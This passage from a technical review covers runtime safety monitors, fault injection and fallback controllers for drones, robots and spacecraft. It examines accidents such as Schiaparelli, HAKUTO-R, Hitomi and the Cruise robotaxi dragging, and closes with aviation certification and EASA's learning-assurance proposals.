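| 20% | 0%; 21% | 24%; 100% | 16%; 54% | 20%; 66% |

The shield with a fixed tolerance blocked nothing at a limit of 20 per cent, so the drone crashed as often as it did without a shield. The two shields with added permissions stayed within the limit in all three cases, although a strict limit left the controller little choice beyond the safest actions.

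*RECREG* (2026) divides the total risk in advance, giving each step a budget $\epsilon_t$. The shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is within that step's budget. If the budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy meets the limit from the start, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. For a run of unlimited length, the budgets have to shrink. With a total of 1 per cent, they could be 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, but the tenth step would have only about 0.001 per cent, and the shield would nearly always use the backup policy.

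A budget can also depend on what happens during the run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a risk budget after each action, using the highest risk across all the environment behaviours its model permits. *ProSh* (2025) also pairs each state with a budget but limits the expected discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at step 100 has a weight of 0.37. If a failure has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 therefore allows a failure probability of up to about 2.7 per cent over 100 steps.

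Heck and colleagues assume that the shield is given the correct model and the true state. If a network judges the state, its misses must count against the same budget. The drone with its original monitor makes an unsafe selection with probability 0.0005 per step, so by simple addition a total budget of 1 per cent lasts 20 steps. An exact calculation allows 29, because some flights end early with an alarm. At the fog example's risk of 0.005 per step, the budget lasts two steps.

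## Experiments with injected faults and fallback controllers

An experiment runs the real software, and sometimes the real vehicle, so it includes delays, wheel slip and other effects that the model behind a proof may leave out. Parts seldom fail by themselves during a test, so engineers use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and observing how the system responds.

### What an injected fault tests

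The effect of a fault depends on where engineers inject it. *FaultGene* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests of a self-driving system, in which real computing hardware runs against simulated surroundings. The tests injected one, three or five bit flips into the programs for perception, planning or control. Faults in control reduced mission success the most, because the control program's output goes directly to the actuators, and faults in perception generally reduced it the least. Other perception errors may do more harm, since a flipped bit may spoil only one image, whereas a health monitor that misjudges fog can repeat its error in every image.

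*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faults into high-level mission commands shortly before critical decisions, such as at the edge of a restricted zone. This tests whether the monitor reacts while recovery is still possible.

Some injected faults never lead to danger. *EAST* (2026) reports 1,600 runs with faults injected into digital twins (detailed simulations of physical systems). In 699 runs, the system violated at least one safety requirement. In another 531, the intended dangerous situation arose and the system handled it. The remaining 370 had neither outcome, so they provide little evidence about how the system handles danger. Counting them as successes would make the system look safer than it is. Each run had a matching run without the fault, which helps show whether the fault caused a violation.

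### A barrier filter for a satellite

In *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, Pilone and Bucchioni (2026) simulated a satellite that inspects another object in orbit and must stay outside a keep-out zone around it. One controller, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, chose a thrust every 10 seconds. It failed in about 7 per cent of simulated inspections.

They then added a control barrier filter between the controller and the thrusters. It requires the following quantity to stay at or above zero:

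$$h = \sqrt{2\,a_{\max}\,d} + v$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the zone, $a_{\max}$ is the satellite's maximum acceleration, and $v$ is the rate of change of the distance, which is negative during an approach. The square root is the highest approach speed from which the satellite can still stop in time. Among the commands that respect this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's command. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) contrasts such filters with Simplex designs, which switch to a different controller.

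The satellite entered the zone in 33 per cent of episodes without the filter, and there were no violations in 2,000 episodes with it. By the $3/n$ rule, this gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the chance of a violation in a single episode. At that rate, 100 inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one violation. The paper doesn't state which controller produced the 33 per cent figure, so it can't be compared with the 7 per cent failure rate.

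Pilone and Bucchioni describe no injected faults or measurement errors, so the filter apparently received the true state. Both $a_{\max}$ and $d$ can be wrong if the satellite's health is worse than assumed. As an invented example that ignores orbital motion, suppose the satellite can accelerate at 0.01 metres per second squared and is 50 metres from the zone. The filter allows an approach at 1 metre per second. If a thruster failure has halved the available acceleration, stopping takes 100 metres.

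An error in position could be just as dangerous. One planner in the study did not track the satellite's drift, so it planned manoeuvres from the wrong position, and the satellite entered the zone in 32.5 per cent of episodes. A filter that relied on the same wrong position would calculate the wrong distance.

### A delivery robot with two fallback controllers

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a Simplex system built for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The decision module predicts the state that the main controller's command will lead to. It accepts the command only if that state is in a precomputed set from which at least one fallback controller can recover. One fallback drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states than the other, which drives at 1.5 metres per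 second and recovers faster on average. The robot can begin its recovery with the slower fallback and then switch to the faster one.

The injected fault reversed the main controller's steering. The team first ran 4,000 simulations in which the robot moved exactly as in the model and the decision module received the robot's exact state. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep every run within the limit, and the largest deviation was 0.98 metres.

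They then used Gazebo, a robot simulator, with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and finally the physical robot. In both, the decision module had only estimates of the robot's state. Predictions of 0.05 and 0.25 seconds were now too short, even though the proof had not changed. The table adds up the hardware results for three circular tracks, with each fallback alone and with both together:

| Prediction | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
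|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The longer prediction works as a safety margin, but the team chose its length by experiment. They saw no violations in 70 interventions, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model, so that the margin could come from a proof instead.

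All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when both fallbacks were available and the robot switched directly to the faster one. With either fallback alone, the robot stayed within the limit, so testing the two separately would not have revealed the problem.

These tests used a conventional main controller. Only three final runs, on an urban track, used a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallbacks intervened three times, not counting activations at the start and end of the route.

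Experiments also measure how long decisions take, which is usually just assumed in proofs about switching. Over 81,749 control cycles on the robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. But these cycles cover only about 68 minutes of operation, and the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average. A longer test might include an even slower decision, and the team calls for a formal timing analysis.

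*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation study, tested a learned controller whose training the team had deliberately cut short. On a track with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path with this controller alone and up to 0.94 metres with a fallback. The fallback therefore kept the robot within the limit, which was again 1 metre. But the team's reachability analysis, based on about 1.2 million simulations on random paths, had predicted at most 0.68 metres. Those paths did not cover the worst cases that sharp corners create. The study included 480 runs of eight controllers, and the paper does not specify whether the decision module used the exact position or an estimate.

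### A pendulum and a rover with neural networks

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested Simplex on two machines controlled by neural networks. The first was an inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. A safety monitor read its angles from position encoders and checked whether it was within a region from which the fallback controller could recover. When someone pushed the pendulum too hard for the network to handle, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network.

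In 10,000 measurements, this system's slowest pass through the control loop took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's output arrives late. To save time, it checks the present state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory push the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts, though they say this never happened in their experiments.

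The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner to limit the rover's speed near obstacles and stop it when it came too close. The team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, with the monitor limiting its speed in several places.

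Nesti and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in sample runs but don't count failures, so they give no failure rate. They didn't inject faults into the encoders or the scanner. On the rover, the network and the monitor both used the scanner's distances, so a scanner fault could give both of them wrong distances.

### When the right fallback depends on health

In these Simplex designs, the fallback is supposed to be safe whatever is wrong with the main controller. A fault in the vehicle itself can make it unsafe. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) tested two fallbacks on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow an abrupt change in its target position. It ran each fallback with four variants of the main controller, once with full rotor control and once with reduced control. The table shows how many runs the drone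 completed:

| Fallback | Full control | Reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Projected | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The raw fallback makes large corrections that rescue a healthy drone. When the rotors are weakened, the same corrections push them to their limits and the drone tips over. A mode selector that always used the raw fallback would therefore choose unsafely when the rotors were weak. The sixteen simulated runs show that switching to a fallback safely can require a correct health estimate, though they provide little evidence about other drones.

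Some experiments test the whole sequence from fault to recovery. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a real drone had to detect a stopped motor and adjust its controller. In two flights at 1 metre per second, software stopped a motor and the drone stayed within 0.34 metres of its planned path. In another flight, a propeller struck a sponge and its motor stopped.

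*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) describes ten simulated rotor failures. Detection took 1.3 seconds on average, and the drone recovered in eight runs. With so few runs, the true rate of failed recoveries could be as high as 51 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### The cost of needless fallback

Needless switches to a fallback can also do harm. Within ten steps, the delivery drone has a 17 per cent chance of landing because of a false alarm and a 0.44 per cent chance of an unsafe selection. If every unsafe selection and one in 40 needless landings caused an injury, the two would do about the same amount of harm.

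In the 2025 study by Jäger and colleagues, making the fallback available slowed the robot on the track with sharp corners, from an average of 0.73 metres per second with the fully trained controller alone to 0.49. On a smoothly curving track, it made almost no difference to the average speed. Once the fallback took over, it had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds, enough to cover about 6 metres at its top speed. The newer design has no fixed waiting time and returns control as soon as the robot is back in a region where switching is safe.

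The newer robot estimates the curvature of its path from nearby waypoints. Using few waypoints makes the estimate sensitive to noise and causes needless switches, while using many can hide a sharp turn. The team used many on the physical robot, but a sudden change in the planned path still caused one brief needless switch. Nesti and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in a corridor only about two metres wide. They kept the rover's side safety zones small to avoid constant stops, arguing that the network never drives faster than 1 metre per second. Their simulated attack broke that assumption by doubling the speed, although the speed limits near obstacles still applied.

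*Synergistic Simplex* aims to reduce needless braking by letting the verified safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. If the learned obstacle detector is the only part that fails, the original safety guarantee still holds. If lane detection fails too, the probability of unsafe behaviour is

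$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

where $f_1$ is the probability that the lane error leads to unsafe behaviour by itself, $f_2$ is the same probability for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.4. It would be 0.2 if the safety layer ignored lane detection, and 0.6 without a safety layer. The paper's experiments inject missed obstacles but assume that lane detection and all sensors work, so they do not test the case in which the extra risk arises.

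### Faults in the health monitor

In most of these experiments, the fault is in the vehicle or the main controller, and the monitor works as designed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that inject faults into the health monitor itself seem rare, though a short literature search may have missed some. For the delivery drone, such a test could freeze the alarm in its silent state and then disable the navigation sensor. The drone would keep flying every time unless another component detected that the monitor had stopped working.

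There is slightly more evidence about faults that differ from those used to set up a monitor. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) set up a warning system using one drone that lost control of its yaw, the direction it faces, then tested it on two other drones with different properties and controllers. The system detected every flyaway, even though these lacked the sideways oscillations typical of the original failure. On one of the two drones, it gave false alarms in 8 per cent of normal flights. These results are encouraging, but all the failures were forms of instability caused by the controller, and a frozen position sensor might give no such warning.

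The available flight data limit fault-injection tests. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses two datasets, one with only 18 flights. In both, any fault is present for the whole flight, so the data cannot be used to measure how long a monitor takes to detect a new fault. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that many recent studies of drone faults rely on simulation or test rigs, so it is unclear how well their methods would work in realistic flights.

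### Faults that nobody injected

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using tests to find failure modes and set the thresholds of run-time monitors. This makes good use of test results, but the monitor's design may then leave out faults that were missing from the tests.

The drone shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose the injected faults represent 95 per cent of the sensor failures that occur in operation, and the monitor detects all 300 of them. Its miss rate for these faults is then at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For the other 5 per cent of failures there is no evidence, so in the worst case it misses them all. The overall miss rate could be as high as

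$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

The drone's risk of an unsafe selection in the first step could therefore be 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006. Running 300,000 trials with the same kinds of fault would reduce this only to about 0.0005. The 95 per cent figure must also come from outside the tests, because injecting known faults doesn't show how common unknown ones are.

Testing combinations of faults takes far longer than testing them one at a time. *FaultGene* estimates that automation cuts the time to prepare 20 types of fault from 240 hours to about 3, but each test run still takes 12 minutes. Running 300 tests for each type would take 50 days on one test rig. Running 300 tests for each of the 190 possible pairs would take about 475 days.

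## Accidents and incidents in which a system chose the wrong mode

Accident investigations cover combinations of faults and circumstances that testing left out. In the three spacecraft losses and the road collision described here, most of the sensors worked, but the software wrongly estimated the vehicle's condition and then chose a mode that caused or worsened the damage.

### Schiaparelli: landing completed in mid-air

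The European Space Agency launched Schiaparelli, a test lander, in March 2016, and it reached Mars in October. Its software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit, and used a radar to calculate its altitude. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the official inquiry's account of the lander's crash.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the IMU could measure, and the IMU set a flag to indicate this. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, but it was swinging back and forth. This made the calculated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. The swinging soon died down, but the error remained.

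A radar measures distance along its beam, so the software had to convert this into an altitude:

$$\text{altitude} = \text{distance} \times \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the estimated angle between the beam and straight down. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a correct distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. A consistency check did find that the radar and the IMU disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar data anyway, because landing without radar was impossible, and combined them with the wrong orientation. It had no check to rule out an altitude below the ground.

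Schiaparelli's negative altitude estimate met the conditions for the last phase of landing. The lander dropped its parachute and fired its thrusters, but switched them off after 3 seconds instead of 30, while it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, it also activated the systems meant for use on the ground. It hit the surface about 34 seconds after the thrusters stopped, at roughly 150 metres per second.

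The inquiry found no sign of a fault in the IMU. The project team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer, and nobody had measured its duration when accepting the unit. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag. The team had not considered the flag a danger because its parachute model predicted much gentler swings. The inquiry traces the crash to specified algorithms and mentions no learned component.

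NASA's Mars Polar Lander may have made a similar error in 1999 by shutting down its engines too early. A magnetic sensor in each leg was supposed to detect touchdown and trigger the shutdown. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found compelling evidence of a premature shutdown. But no flight data confirm it, and the board could not rule out other causes.

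### HAKUTO-R: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. The software estimated altitude from an inertial measurement unit and compared the estimate with readings from a laser rangefinder. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software treated the mismatch as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on, according to ispace (2023).

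At the scheduled landing time, the lander's estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued its final descent at less than 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel and fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 metres per second, according to SpaceNews. A hand-written filter made the software ignore such readings. SpaceNews quotes ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, as saying that the company deliberately designed the software this way to protect against a failed sensor.

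This filter would have suited the original landing site, a plain with few craters. The company chose a new site after the main design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a rangefinder fault produces a 3-kilometre jump in one landing out of 1,000, and the terrain of the plain produces one in 100,000. After a jump, the belief in a sensor fault is

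$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.00001} \approx 0.99$$

A route that crosses a 3-kilometre cliff is certain to produce a jump, so the same reading gives a belief of only about 0.001. The filter was a reasonable rule under the original site's health model, but a different model applied at the new site.

Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R had the same weakness. Both compared an IMU-based estimate with a direct measurement of the distance to the ground, and both treated only the measuring instrument as a possible source of error. Always trusting the instrument would also be unsafe. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that investigators identified a problem with an altitude sensor after ispace lost its second lander in June 2025.

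### Hitomi: a safe mode that accelerated the spin

Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched in February 2016. It measured its rotation with gyroscopes and its orientation with star trackers, cameras that recognise star patterns. Gyroscopes have a small, steady error called a bias. The software estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscope readings with those of a star tracker, then subtracted it.

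JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from partial telemetry and simulations. On 26 March, after the satellite had turned towards a new target, the software reset the bias estimate, using settings that made it jump at first and then settle as star data arrived. This time the star tracker dropped out almost at once, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating, and it set the satellite turning by using the reaction wheels to counter that rotation.

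The tracker recovered about four minutes later. In that time, a false rate of 21.7 degrees per hour adds up to about 1.4 degrees. The software rejected star data that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, so it discarded the correct reading, and the gap kept growing.

A sun sensor could have revealed the error, but the designers had left it out of the decision to enter safe hold. The sensor worked properly only within a 20-degree range, and the satellite could point up to 30 degrees from the sun during normal observations, so using the sensor might have caused needless safe holds and lost observing time. The software instead calculated the sun's direction from the wrong orientation, so the check contained the same error it was supposed to catch. At the last contact, almost six hours after the problem began, the angle to the sun was about 123 degrees.

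Meanwhile, the reaction wheels kept accumulating momentum. Magnetic devices normally slow them down, but those devices depend on a correct orientation estimate. When the momentum exceeded its limit, the software switched to a safe hold that controls the satellite with thrusters. The software followed its rule for a real problem with the wheels, but the thruster settings were wrong.

Operators had uploaded these settings four weeks earlier, after extending a boom had changed the satellite's mass distribution. A contractor's operator, doing this task for the first time, did not know to convert some negative numbers to positive ones, and nobody checked the result in the simulator. In safe hold, the thrusters accelerated the rotation instead of stopping it. JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up about half an hour later. Its solar panels could withstand rotation up to about 150 degrees per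 second, roughly 25,000 times the satellite's rate before safe hold.

Hitomi also had a gentler safe mode, which used the reaction wheels. According to JAXA's analysis, a sun sensor with a wider field of view could have triggered that mode early, reset the bias estimate and avoided the use of the thrusters. As with Schiaparelli, the investigation describes conventional control logic and no learned component.

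### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it should not continue its trip. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal. The engineering document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

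According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car's software decided whether to pull over or stay where it was after a collision based partly on whether the impact was at the front or the side. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body largely hid her from the laser scanners. The software placed her in the wrong position, classified the frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had a location error. Pulling over would therefore have achieved little even if no one had been underneath the car.

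A side camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

At least one part of the system was learned. Koopman writes that before the collision, a machine-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the car accelerated while she was still crossing its lane. He does not identify a learned component in the later decision to pull over.

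Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. This resembles the rule for belief supports, which allows a mode only if it is safe in every possible state. If "never" is taken strictly, Koopman's recommendation would keep the car in place after almost every collision, because sensors can seldom completely rule out a trapped person.

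Designers could set the tolerable risk by comparing the harms of the two outcomes. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should pull over only when the probability that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. The car would then need evidence about the space beneath it, which an estimate of the impact's direction does not provide.

### When stopping blocks the road

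Staying put can also cause harm. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they may proceed. So many requests arrived at once that staff were late to answer them.

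A power cut can leave a whole fleet waiting for confirmation at once, even though waiting may be sensible for a single car. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 60 requests arrive per minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 20 minutes. A safety analysis of a single car could easily miss this, because its waiting time depends on the other cars. The danger also depends on where the cars stop, since a stopped car can do harm by blocking an ambulance.

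### Whether a model would have contained the failure

A reachability proof that takes the estimate as given would have missed the errors in Schiaparelli, HAKUTO-R and the Cruise car, because the chosen mode broadly suited the estimate. For each case, the table gives the assumption that engineers would have had to write down and question, and what each type of model would have needed to include the failure:

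| Case | Assumption | Reachability model | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | The IMU's flag lasts at most 15 milliseconds | Separate true and estimated orientations, and a flag of any length | Swings beyond the IMU's range, with no broken part |
| HAKUTO-R | A large jump in measured altitude means a sensor fault | The terrain on the new route, and separate true and estimated altitudes | The filter rejects a correct reading |
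| Hitomi, before safe hold | Star data continue to arrive after a reset | A tracker that can drop out at any time | One wrong orientation estimate affects both control and the sun check |
| Hitomi, in safe hold | The thruster settings on board are correct | The settings actually uploaded | An error in the upload makes safe hold fail |
| Cruise | The tracking data show where the person is at impact | A person hidden under the car | A hidden person leads to a wrong impact type |

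The result of a reachability analysis for Schiaparelli would have depended on how long the model allowed the IMU's saturation flag to last. The calculated altitude turns negative when the orientation error exceeds 90 degrees. If the IMU can measure up to 200 degrees per second and the real swings cancel out, the error reaches 90 degrees after 0.45 seconds. A model that limits the flag to 0.015 seconds allows an error of only 3 degrees, so the design would pass. With no limit on the duration, the analysis would find a path on which the thrusters switch off kilometres above the ground.

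A fault tree for Hitomi would have been sensitive to the thruster settings. Suppose the satellite has a 0.1 probability of needing safe hold each year, and engineers estimate that safe hold fails once in 1,000 uses. The risk of losing the satellite this way is 0.0001 per year. With the wrong settings on board, safe hold fails every time and the risk rises to 0.1 per year. A tree drawn before launch would still show the lower figure unless engineers updated it after the upload.

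Fault trees that list only broken components would have left out much of what caused these events. Schiaparelli's IMU and HAKUTO-R's rangefinder both worked, and the technical investigation of the Cruise collision found no hardware or software failure. Koopman describes the Cruise car's problems as functional insufficiencies, meaning the system worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

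### Limits of case reports

These assumptions are easier to list after an accident than before launch, when Schiaparelli's engineers would have faced a much longer list in which the duration of one flag was a minor entry. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the other root causes the inquiry found would probably never have come to light. A successful landing would have hidden the inadequate parachute model and the missing altitude check.

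Case reports also don't record how often a system faced a similar situation and chose correctly. If HAKUTO-R's filter had rejected a reading from a broken rangefinder and the lander had touched down safely, there might have been no public investigation. Accidents alone therefore cannot show whether such filters prevent more losses than they cause.

Records of minor problems can show how software behaves when sensor data stops. JAXA lists 19 star-tracker irregularities on the Hitomi satellite between launch and the day of its loss, none of which destroyed it. Each gave engineers a chance to examine what the software did when star data stopped, but the operations team did not report them in any detail to the agency's safety staff.

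The evidence can be incomplete or come from an interested party. JAXA could not recover the onboard data from Hitomi's most important minutes, so it inferred parts of the sequence. Cruise commissioned the main reports on its collision. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, relies on company documents and interviews with staff and contractors, and leaves the safety of the cars to technical experts. The accompanying engineering report is heavily redacted in places. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible. The California DMV (2023), which suspended Cruise's permits, stated that pulling over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury.

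The cases also provide little evidence of how often learned mode selectors fail. The known errors in the three spacecraft were in hand-written logic, but this does not show that learned logic is safer. If 95 per cent of spacecraft used hand-written logic and both kinds failed equally often, there would be about an 86 per cent chance ($0.95^3$) that three randomly chosen failures all involved hand-written logic.

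## What aviation and road-vehicle rules accept as evidence

Each of these accidents involved an assumption that engineers or operators had not examined closely enough. Certification rules require a manufacturer to write down such assumptions and give evidence for them. An authority or independent assessor then judges whether the evidence is sufficient, but this judgment does not prove that the vehicle is safe.

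### What a certifier signs

When an aviation authority issues a type certificate, it declares that a design complies with a list of requirements within stated operating limits. The manufacturer proposes how to show compliance with each requirement, for example by analysis, test or inspection, and the authority accepts the result or asks for more evidence. If the limits allow crosswinds of up to 30 knots, a crash in a 50-knot crosswind does not make the certificate wrong.

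For the drone, an authority could certify that the mode selector commands a landing whenever the estimated probability of sensor failure exceeds 0.1, and that the monitor misses at most a stated share of failures on certain routes and in certain weather. It could not certify that the drone will never keep flying with a failed sensor.

In countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority usually approves a road vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall later.

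### Severity, probability and rigour

Aviation engineers first ask how much harm a failure could do. The worst credible effect sets a probability target and a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the equipment. The table gives the usual values for large aeroplanes. The last column applies them to the drone with the better navigation sensor from the earlier testing example, which fails once in 100,000 hours:

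| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Development level | Highest miss rate the drone's monitor may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 0.01% |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury of a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 1% |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 100% |

The drone's monitor has a miss rate of 5 per cent, which leaves a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the target for a hazardous effect. If the effect were classed as major, the drone would meet the target without a monitor. Small drones usually come under lighter rules than airliners, but the evidence required depends on the severity of a failure in a similar way.

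Aviation rules assign conventional software a development level, which sets how it must be developed, rather than a failure probability, because such software does not wear out or break at random. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives at level A and 62 at level C, and level A requires an independent check for more of them. Meeting all the objectives shows that the developers worked carefully, but it does not produce a failure rate.

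A learned monitor is software, but it also has a measurable error rate. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. It also treats a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like any other software. The two views are compatible if the requirement states the tolerated error rate. A monitor that misses 0.8 per cent of failures is then correct against a limit of 1 per cent, even though each miss is a wrong answer.

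### Why learned components do not fit traceability

Under DO-178C, engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones until they can link every piece of source code to the requirement it implements. Tests must then exercise the code. This is easy for the drone's selector because the requirement "land if the belief exceeds 0.1" becomes one comparison in the program, and tests just below and just above 0.1 exercise both outcomes.

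Suppose the requirement is "raise an alarm if the camera images show that the navigation sensor has failed", and a neural network implements it. The network may contain a million numbers set by training, and no engineer can link any one of them to part of the requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single image can run every line of a typical network. SAE International and EUROCAE give the same reason for a new standard, which is that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace it to the function the aircraft needs.

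The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to rely on evidence about data and operating conditions. An operational domain describes the conditions in which a system should work, such as weather, light, speed and location. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats this domain as a proxy for traceability. Engineers cannot explain an output by pointing to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions they tested the system for.

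This makes the boundary of the domain part of the safety argument. In the earlier fog example, 60 of every 100 sensor failures happen in fog. Suppose the certificate excludes fog, and the operator's weather check stops nine out of ten foggy flights. That leaves 6 failures in fog and 40 in clear weather. The monitor misses 50 per cent of the failures in fog, which is 3, and 5 per cent of those in clear weather, which is 2. Its miss rate in service is therefore 5 out of 46, or 11 per cent, more than twice the 5 per cent rate for the certified conditions.

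The exclusion also works only if engineers know that fog matters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA's approach depends on these definitions but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a framework for doing so.

### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will follow (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments on the first closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that the second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

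In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared domain. The evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, control over changes and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Developers also have to justify how they selected and labelled their data and explain why the data represent the domain. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones.

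EASA calls the process of producing this evidence "learning assurance". Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. According to mefby's essay, learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which gives a W. According to the same essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and it aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

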